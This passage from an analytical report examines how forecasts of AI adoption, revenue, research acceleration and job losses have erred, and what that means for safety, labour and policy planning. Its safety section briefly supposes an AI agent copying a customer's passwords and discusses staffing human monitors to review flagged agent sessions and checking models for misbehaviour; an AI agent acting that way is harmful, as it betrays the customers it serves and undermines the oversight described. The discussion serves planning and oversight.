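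Schubert traces the link partly to hiring. Remote work led firms to look for more technical and managerial skills, and firms with those skills adopted more AI at a given level of exposure. This would explain why exposure scores, which don't measure a firm's capacity to change, overestimate AI use in some workplaces and underestimate it in others. The effect was substantially larger at firms that later ordered staff back to the office, which does not fit the idea of a steady progression from one technology to the next. Schubert suggests that these firms found remote work unproductive and turned to AI to escape the problem.

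### Selling, fundraising and motivating

AI companies have reasons to exaggerate. Launch claims are partly advertising, and Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) calls business adoption a key metric for investors as both companies move toward going public. Managers may also set high targets to push their staff.

Incentives do not seem to be the main cause of the errors, because forecasters with nothing to sell did no better. Experts whom METR paid for accuracy greatly overestimated how much time AI would save, and independent forecasters underestimated 2025 revenue by more than OpenAI's own projection did.

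Anthropic's projections for 2026 were too low, probably mostly because the company underestimated demand. It ran short of computing capacity that spring, and it would have ordered more chips if it had privately expected so much demand. Incentives could explain some of the error, because beating forecasts impresses investors.

Incentives better explain why the boldest public claims, such as those by Altman and Salesforce about agents, were hard to grade. The audience also matters, since Anthropic's warning that its growth will slow came in its stock-market filing, where overstatement can lead to lawsuits. Comparing what one company tells customers, investors and regulators about the same period would test incentives more cleanly than comparing different companies.

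### A few heavy users

A revenue forecast and a productivity forecast can be wrong in opposite directions because most of the money comes from very few firms. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, estimates from Ramp's payment data that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. In October 2026, median monthly AI spending per employee was $10,200 among the top 1 percent of firms and $801 among the top 10 percent. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee, less than the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription.

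Suppose 1,000 firms of equal size pay an AI company $100 million a year, and ten of them account for $80 million of that. If those ten triple their spending and the other 990 change nothing, revenue rises by 160 percent, to $260 million, while the adoption rate and the typical firm's use stay the same. If the ten firms also become 20 percent more productive, productivity across all 1,000 rises by only 0.2 percent. A forecaster who asked typical firms about their plans would have greatly underestimated revenue, and one who inferred productivity gains from revenue growth would have greatly overestimated those gains.

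This explanation fits the evidence better than any other single one. It accounts for AI revenue multiplying while 89 percent of executives reported no effect on productivity, and it helps explain why forecasts at OpenAI and Anthropic erred in opposite directions. Engineering teams made 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Anthropic sells mainly to engineering teams and businesses, while OpenAI had counted on a mass market of consumers, most of whom pay nothing.

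Concentration also makes revenue hard to forecast from month to month. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, spending per employee at the top 1 percent of firms fell by 9.7 percent in August 2026, to $7,205. Two months later it was about 42 percent higher. Summer holidays and late transactions may explain some of that swing, since Ramp had already revised its July figure upward by about 8 percent. Kharazian adds that the heaviest spenders are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. If investors stopped funding startups, many of these companies would cut back together, and today's revenue forecasts would be too high.

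Ramp's customers are not typical of American business, and Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* warns that they may be early adopters. Ramp's data also leave out much of what the AI companies sell. Businesses on Ramp spent only 0.5 percent more on Anthropic's tokens in October than in September, while Anthropic's total run rate rose by 14 percent. The rest of the growth probably came from customers who pay in other ways, such as large companies that buy through cloud providers.

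### Chip shortages and competition

A chip shortage limits sales, so it should make forecasts too high until new capacity arrives. Anthropic had a shortage in early 2026 and still sold far more than it had projected, so its forecast error would have been larger without the shortage. OpenAI's shortage after the GPT-5 launch may have contributed to its missed user target, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

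Chips are also a poor basis for forecasting revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers was only about 2.4 times as high. A forecast that scaled revenue in line with those costs would have been too low by a factor of about six.

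Anthropic now risks having ordered more computing than its customers will use. It must pay for much of that computing even if they use little of it, and many of them can cut back at short notice. Kahn reports that customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June.

Competition can make a forecast for one vendor wrong even when the market grows as expected. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reports Ramp's figures for April 2026, when the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 3.8 percentage points and the share paying OpenAI fell by 2.9. The share paying for any AI rose by 0.2 points. A forecast that was almost right for the whole market that month could have been badly wrong for either company. However, competition can't explain the underestimate of combined revenue, because money moving between vendors doesn't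 change the total.

Vendors also compete on price, which makes revenue grow more slowly than use. Ramp found that the effective price of a million tokens fell from $1.15 at its peak in March to $0.68 in September, so customers had to buy 69 percent more tokens to keep revenue flat. Kharazian reports a further fall of 21 percent in one month and expects more pressure on prices from SpaceXAI, which 6.3 percent of Ramp's businesses paid in October. A forecaster who predicted token volumes correctly could still greatly overestimate revenue.

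### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will arrive slowly however fast the models improve. They call this view "AI as normal technology" because they expect AI to spread as electricity and the internet did, with large effects that take decades. In their newsletter of the same name, they divide the path from a new model to a changed economy into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies build products from it, individuals learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-20th-century technology because of institutional obstacles, even though modernizing it would save a great deal.

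On this view, forecasts based on what a model can do will be too high and too early, and better models will not correct them. Much of the record agrees. AI's abilities on software tasks have grown faster than LEAP's experts expected, while executives have reported almost no effect on productivity or jobs. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, supplies newer support. Businesses' token use holds steady through the working week and drops sharply at weekends, as their other card spending does. If agents were working around the clock without supervision, use would be more even. (The evidence is weaker for an agent that answers customers, since customers also keep regular hours.)

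Epoch AI argues the opposite, that AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology. Using data on American households, it fitted a trend line to how long past inventions took to spread. On that trend, a product launched in 2022 would be expected to reach 10 percent adoption in about 8 years and 30 percent in about 10.5. Ten percent of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its launch, and 30 percent were about six months later. The comparison is loose because the ChatGPT figures count individuals and the trend counts households. The trend also includes only inventions that eventually reached 70 percent of homes. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap of six to eight years.

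Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access is not diffusion, and that the important questions are how long people use AI and for what. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but that included software for transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 percent between 2023 and 2024.

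Two of their other examples are weaker. They note that under 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose a reasoning model before GPT-5, but that figure covers only free users, who may not have had access. They also argue that ChatGPT's first 100 million users, gained in two months, reflected curiosity, because it took another year to reach 200 million. Growth has since recovered, and ChatGPT had 500 million users by April 2025 and more than 800 million by that December. Like the flat months in Ramp's data, the slowdown was a poor predictor of later growth.

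Epoch AI also estimates that tokens per OpenAI user may have grown up to twentyfold between November 2023 and October 2024, as token volume rose fiftyfold while the number of users roughly tripled. Longer answers account for an unknown share of that growth. Epoch AI acknowledges that most people use the best models very little, and that paying subscribers fell from about 5.5 to 4 percent of ChatGPT's users between January 2024 and April 2025.

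The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than about which measure counts. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) shows how far the measures diverge. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI in at least one function, and 36 percent of them worked at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. Ramp found that 55.9 percent of its businesses paid for AI in September 2026. The Census Bureau's rate that month was 23.8 percent. A forecast of 50 percent would have been much too low by McKinsey's measure, roughly right by Ramp's and about twice too high by the Census Bureau's.

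Narayanan and Kapoor make their view hard to refute. They write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it, and they decline to describe what 2035 will look like. But according to a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said in an interview that he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. ChatGPT agent failed that test in 2025, and by July 2026 OpenAI's more popular agents had reached only about 1 percent of ChatGPT's users.

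Revenue is the strongest evidence against slow diffusion, since by Kahn's account about 80 percent of Anthropic's came from businesses that pay according to how much they use. But spending is concentrated, so Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably reply that a technology 1 percent of firms use intensively has not yet diffused. The disagreement is then about whether other firms will eventually use AI as heavily as these firms do. If they will, forecasts based on today's typical firm will be too low, and if they won't, forecasts extrapolated from today's revenue will be too high.

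Ramp's data are slightly more consistent with the second possibility. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, from June 2026, put monthly spending per employee at $7,449 for the top 1 percent of firms and $11.38 for the median firm. By October, spending had grown by 37 percent at the top firms and 43 percent at the median firm. Kharazian calls the median firm's growth sluggish, which is true in dollars, since it rose by only about $5. If the median firm's spending kept growing at that rate, it would take about four and a half years to reach what the top 10 percent spend now. Its use would rise faster than its spending if token prices kept falling.

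## What the errors mean for safety, labor and policy forecasts

Safety teams, labor economists and governments have to hire, train and build before they know whether a forecast of AI uptake was right, and they often rely on someone else's forecast. They can allow for its likely error by checking how far off similar forecasts have been.

### Correcting a forecast by past errors

The usual method is to divide each past outcome by its forecast, take the natural logarithm of each ratio, and compute the average and spread of the logarithms. Forecasters can then shift a new forecast by the average and use the spread to set the width of the range around it. Logarithms treat an outcome of twice the forecast and an outcome of half the forecast as equal and opposite errors. The ratios in that case, 2 and 0.5, average 1.25, which would make the forecasts look too low overall, while their logarithms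 average zero.

Four of the revenue forecasts from earlier sections give these figures:

| Run-rate forecast | Actual ÷ forecast | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2025 survey median, three companies, end of 2025 | 1.9 | 0.64 |
| Anthropic's goal for the end of 2025 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Anthropic's best case for the end of 2026, as of October | 3.1 | 1.13 |
| OpenAI's outlook for November 2026 | 0.8 | −0.22 |
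| Average | | 0.39 |

An average of 0.39 means that revenue was typically *e*^0.39, or about 1.5, times the forecast. A new forecast of $100 billion would therefore become $147 billion. The logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.62, and the range that should hold the next ratio 80 percent of the time is

exp(0.39 ± 1.64 × 0.62 × √(1 + 1/4)).

The 1.64 comes from the *t*-distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only four cases. The range is 0.48 to 4.6, or $48 billion to $456 billion.

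The result changes a great deal with the choice of cases:

| Cases used | Corrected forecast | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| All four | $147 billion | $48–456 billion |
| Without Anthropic's 2026 forecast | $115 billion | $43–306 billion |
| Anthropic's base case for 2026 instead of its best case | $158 billion | $41–598 billion |
| Only the two that looked about a year or more ahead | $243 billion | $66–894 billion |
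| All four, plus OpenAI's 10 percent goal for ChatGPT agent | $59 billion | $1.6 billion–$2.1 trillion |

It is reasonable to leave out the ChatGPT agent goal because it concerned users instead of revenue. But a forecaster who wants to know how new AI products perform against their makers' targets would have to include it, and that one case changes the correction from upward to downward.

The four cases are also not a random sample, since two became public through leaks. Nor are they independent, because the survey's combined figure for 2025 includes Anthropic's revenue, which is another case in the table. The average logarithm is only about 1.3 standard errors above zero, so these cases don't establish that revenue forecasts tend to be too low. They give more support for widening a forecast's range than for raising the forecast.

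Capability forecasts have the same problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the best score on a hard coding benchmark to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent, 2.4 times the 2026 forecast, soon after the survey closed in December 2025. The test had only 15 problems, so the 2026 forecast was off by about three problems.

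The best number for a planner to pick from a wide range depends on how much harm overestimating and underestimating would each do. Suppose a newspaper seller loses $1 on each unsold paper and $3 in profit on each customer who finds none left. She should stock enough to meet demand on 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75 percent, of days. In the four-case example, a planner with the same ratio of losses should plan for the 75th percentile, which is 2.5 times the forecast. If the losses were reversed, the planner should use the 25th percentile, which is 0.87 times the forecast.

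### Monitoring and risk thresholds

The number of people a company needs to monitor its models depends on how much customers use them. Suppose a company expects customers to run a million agent sessions a day. Its software flags one session in a thousand, and a reviewer can read 50 flagged sessions a day, so it hires 20 reviewers. If use is 3.1 times the forecast, as it was for Anthropic's 2026 forecast, the software flags 3,100 sessions a day and the reviewers can read only about a third of them. If customers run half a million sessions, the company has hired ten more reviewers than it needs.

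An idle reviewer costs a day's pay, but a missing one may leave unread a flag about an agent that is copying a customer's passwords. A company that considers a missing reviewer nine times as bad as an idle one should staff for the 90th percentile of possible workloads. If workload forecasts had the same errors as the revenue forecasts above, that would mean about 91 reviewers instead of 20. Sessions may be even harder to forecast than revenue, because the amount of work each user gives an agent also changes.

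Monitoring software also needs chips. A company that underestimates demand runs short of chips when it has the most use to monitor, and must then choose between using them for monitoring and renting them to customers.

Expected progress also determines when some precautions begin. To meet the threshold for AI-driven research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' progress to double in pace, so that they improve as much in one year as they would have in two. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and that a continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring still more acceleration.

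In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which ran the programmer trials, compared this with the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two.

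METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so "less than 2" was accurate but misleading, and "about 2" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned toward thinking the models had not.

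METR published a broader *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the same day, after 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October.

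On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only that model.

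Acting on expectations makes sense here because by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is months old. Anthropic admitted in a November 2 filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

But a company that treats a threshold as met because of what it expects is relying on a forecast, and outsiders can't evaluate this one. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Anthropic had METR redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, saying it could help competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also has mixed incentives. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its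 S-1* that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, so the announcement is both a warning about risk and good news for investors.

Outside forecasters had expected much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If he was forecasting the same quantity that METR measured, he expected 15 to 30 percent more progress than at the old pace, and METR found about 100 percent more, which is three to seven times the increase he forecast.

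### Why public figures miss use inside the labs

No one could have foreseen this from public uptake figures. Anthropic's staff don't pay for Claude, so their use adds nothing to the company's revenue, and a business survey counts the whole company as one firm. Even a hypothetical 10,000 people using internal models all day at AI companies would equal less than 0.001 percent of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users.

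Some models never reach the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than the company's best released one. Its public uptake is zero. METR therefore dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them, which placed them on the same timeline as public launches. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in otherwise unchanged progress, but that the internal models rule this out.

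Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. In informal Slack polls in October, its staff said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. That caution is justified, because programmers in METR's own trial misjudged how AI affected their speed.

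Even if each researcher works much faster, overall progress may only double. Cotra (2026) calculates what a doubling would require in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.) AI models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each contributed half of past growth and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. If algorithms contributed two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra uses a factor of two to three.

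Better algorithms require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so research output is proportional to √(labor × computing). With computing fixed, doubling or tripling output takes four to nine times as much labor. Since ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, she puts the necessary speed-up at about ten times today's pace, but says it could be substantially more or less.

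Her figure is close to the 12 from the Slack polls, but the two could match by chance, since hers comes from a simple model and the other from an emoji vote. If experiments depend much more on labor than on computing, the necessary speed-up is smaller. Even a fourfold speed-up would be far greater than what ordinary workers experience. In the US survey, they reported that AI saved them about 2 percent of their working time. A safety forecast based on their reports would miss most of what is happening at Anthropic.

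For safety, a forecast that is too low usually does more harm than one that is too high. If Anthropic has declared the threshold too early, it will take some precautions sooner than it needed to, such as recording critical AI development work, using AI to look for misbehavior by staff and models, and testing its models' alignment more systematically. If it had declared too late, a model it did not understand could have helped build its successor before those precautions were in place. A forecast that is too high can also do harm, because regulators and staff may take the next warning less seriously if nothing follows from this one.

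### Jobs

Forecasts of job losses often start from exposure scores or launch claims, neither of which measures employment. Actual use and time savings have been well below what exposure scores would imply if read as forecasts. The effect of time savings on jobs also depends on whether employers sell more, cut prices, hire less or let workers keep the time.

Headlines tend to omit these steps. In September 2026 Anthropic described how the American job market could change under three levels of disruption. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) covered the scenarios under a headline with a single number and a four-year deadline. A scenario can't be graded as a forecast unless it comes with a probability.

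In McKinsey's *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers may have to move to new occupations over the next decade. The number could be as low as 6 million or as high as 16 million, depending on how fast companies adopt automation and how that affects demand for labor. They also think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, so the estimate is not a forecast of unemployment.

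Evidence based on actual use suggests that wages may react before employment does. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using the Anthropic Economic Index. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in the occupations with the heaviest Claude use, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok estimate a loss of $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Someone who forecast job losses from exposure scores would have been wrong about jobs and missed the slower wage growth. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm, and their comparison cannot separate AI from anything else that held back wages in those occupations after 2023. The Danish study described earlier found almost no effect on earnings.

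Slow adoption by firms is also a poor reason to conclude that workers are safe. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The report found 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the US, about 1.5 million fewer than the 2005–19 trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". Layoff counts and unemployment figures would show little of this shortfall.

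The researchers suggest AI as one cause, but say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. AI is unlikely to have started the decline, because in September 2023, five months in, only 3.7 percent of businesses were using it to produce goods or services.

The 1.5 million gap is also a forecast error, because it is the difference between actual employment and an extrapolation. If the underlying growth of white-collar work has slowed by about 0.65 percentage points a year since 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, that would account for the whole gap. A slowdown half as large would account for half of it.

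American executives reported that AI had cut their headcount by 0.09 percent over three years. If AI had caused the whole gap, the loss would be roughly 1 percent of American jobs, more than ten times what they reported. Executives may fail to count people they never hired, but for AI to explain the whole gap, they would have to have overlooked nearly all of the loss. AI therefore probably explains a minority of the gap so far.

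AI may have a larger effect on people starting their careers. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while it hardly changed across the whole economy. At the 15 largest technology companies, people with up to a year of experience made up 15 percent of new hires in 2023 and about 7 percent by late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. After that drop, LEAP's median expert expects the share to stay near 7 percent through 2040.

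Employers can also act on a forecast before it comes true. A bank that expects AI to do its junior analysts' work next year may stop hiring junior analysts now. Those jobs disappear while the bank still uses little AI. If the forecast turns out too high, the bank will be short of experienced analysts several years later.

Governments that overestimate job losses may spend money retraining people whose jobs were never at risk, and may frighten students away from useful careers. If they underestimate the losses, people lose their income before help is ready, because it takes years to organize. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that only about one in seven of the 11 million affected workers could switch jobs with little or no retraining, which leaves more than 9 million who would need substantial preparation.

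Some policies are worth adopting whether AI uptake exceeds forecasts or falls short of them. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three presidents, who wants the government to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Those jobs would help unemployed graduates whether AI or interest rates had kept them out of work. But Sperling would pay for them from AI's productivity gains, which most executives say they have not yet seen.

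### Data centers, power and rules

Data centers and power lines take years to build, so companies and utilities commit money based on forecasts of demand several years ahead. Data centers of at least 100 megawatts had a total capacity of 36 gigawatts worldwide in 2024. The International Energy Agency projects 62 to 108 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and LEAP's median expert expects 92. The agency's high and low figures differ by 46 gigawatts, more than the 2024 total.

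Forecasts of AI demand have mostly extrapolated revenue, but its growth rate keeps changing. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that revenue at the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized eightfold rate when he wrote. Extrapolating the 2024 rate through 2025 would have underestimated revenue by about a third.

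Total revenue growth can accelerate this way even if no company's growth does. Suppose one company has 70 percent of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has 30 percent and grows tenfold. Total revenue rises 5.5-fold in the first year. By then the faster company has 55 percent of the total, so revenue grows 7.1-fold the next year. A forecaster who accounts for each company's share would expect this acceleration. But the faster company's growth can also slow, as Anthropic's did in the summer of 2026. A forecaster who had corrected for past underestimates by adopting the newest rate, eightfold growth, would have projected a rise from $30.4 billion to $243 billion at the end of 2026. The combined run rate seems likely to reach about $150 billion if recent trends hold, which would make that forecast about 60 percent too high.

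For an AI company, ordering too much computing can cost far more than ordering too little. Anthropic got through its 2026 shortage at moderate cost, but its computing commitments are now nearly seven times the $131 billion it has on hand, by Mowshowitz's figure. Based on those costs alone, it should plan for less than its central forecast. It has ordered heavily anyway, presumably because it also fears losing customers to rivals permanently.

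Overestimating AI demand is less costly for the electricity grid than for the chips it powers. A new power line can still serve homes, factories and electric cars, though households may pay for it in the meantime, while specialized AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. If planners build too little power, data centers wait for connections or compete with other customers, and prices rise. A government can therefore reasonably plan more generously for power lines than an investor does for data centers.

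The Bureau of Economic Analysis advises forecasters of AI's economic effects to account for the uncertainty and inconsistency of businesses' expectations. Businesses have overestimated adoption at some times and underestimated it at others, so a forecaster should widen the range without shifting it. If the typical error is 2 percentage points, an expected adoption rate of 28 percent should have an 80 percent range of roughly 25 to 31 percent.

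That range is narrow compared with the uncertainty about the gains from adoption. An economic forecast multiplies the share of firms using AI by the gain per firm, and the CFO survey's two estimates of the gain for 2025 were 0.6 and 1.8 percent. An error of 3 points on an adoption share of 28 percent changes the product by 11 percent, while using the higher estimate of the gain instead of the lower one triples it. A finance ministry that forecasts tax revenue from AI should therefore put most of its effort into estimating the gain. Overestimating it will lead the ministry to spend money it never receives, while underestimating it will lead the ministry to borrow more than it needs for a few years, which is usually easier to correct.

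Legislators also rely on uptake forecasts, though less openly, when they set a rule's start date or the level of use above which it applies. In 18 months, revenue that triples every year grows about fivefold, while an adoption rate that rises by 4 points a year gains only 6 points. An 18-month delay can therefore be reasonable for a rule about office software but much too long for one about the most advanced models.

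If a law takes effect at a set level of AI adoption, its timing depends heavily on which measure the law uses. A rule that began when half of businesses used AI would already be in force by McKinsey's or Ramp's figures, but years away by the Census Bureau's. Another change in the Census question could also trigger the rule, even if actual use stayed the same.

A regulatory trigger based on the number of public users would miss a model that a company uses only internally. It could also come too late for products that grow quickly, because few regulators could hire and train inspectors in under two months. OpenAI's count of weekly agent users doubled from 5 million to 10 million in that time in 2026, partly because the later figure included a second product.

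A rule that starts too early burdens companies and may regulate the wrong product. A law written in early 2025 for general-purpose browser agents would have covered a product that soon had fewer than a million weekly users, and might have missed the coding agents that later had ten times as many. A rule that starts too late has to change products that people already depend on, despite opposition from their makers and users. Legislators can reduce both problems by requiring companies to report internal and external use from the start, which is cheap, and delaying the expensive requirements until use reaches a set level or a fixed date arrives, whichever comes first.
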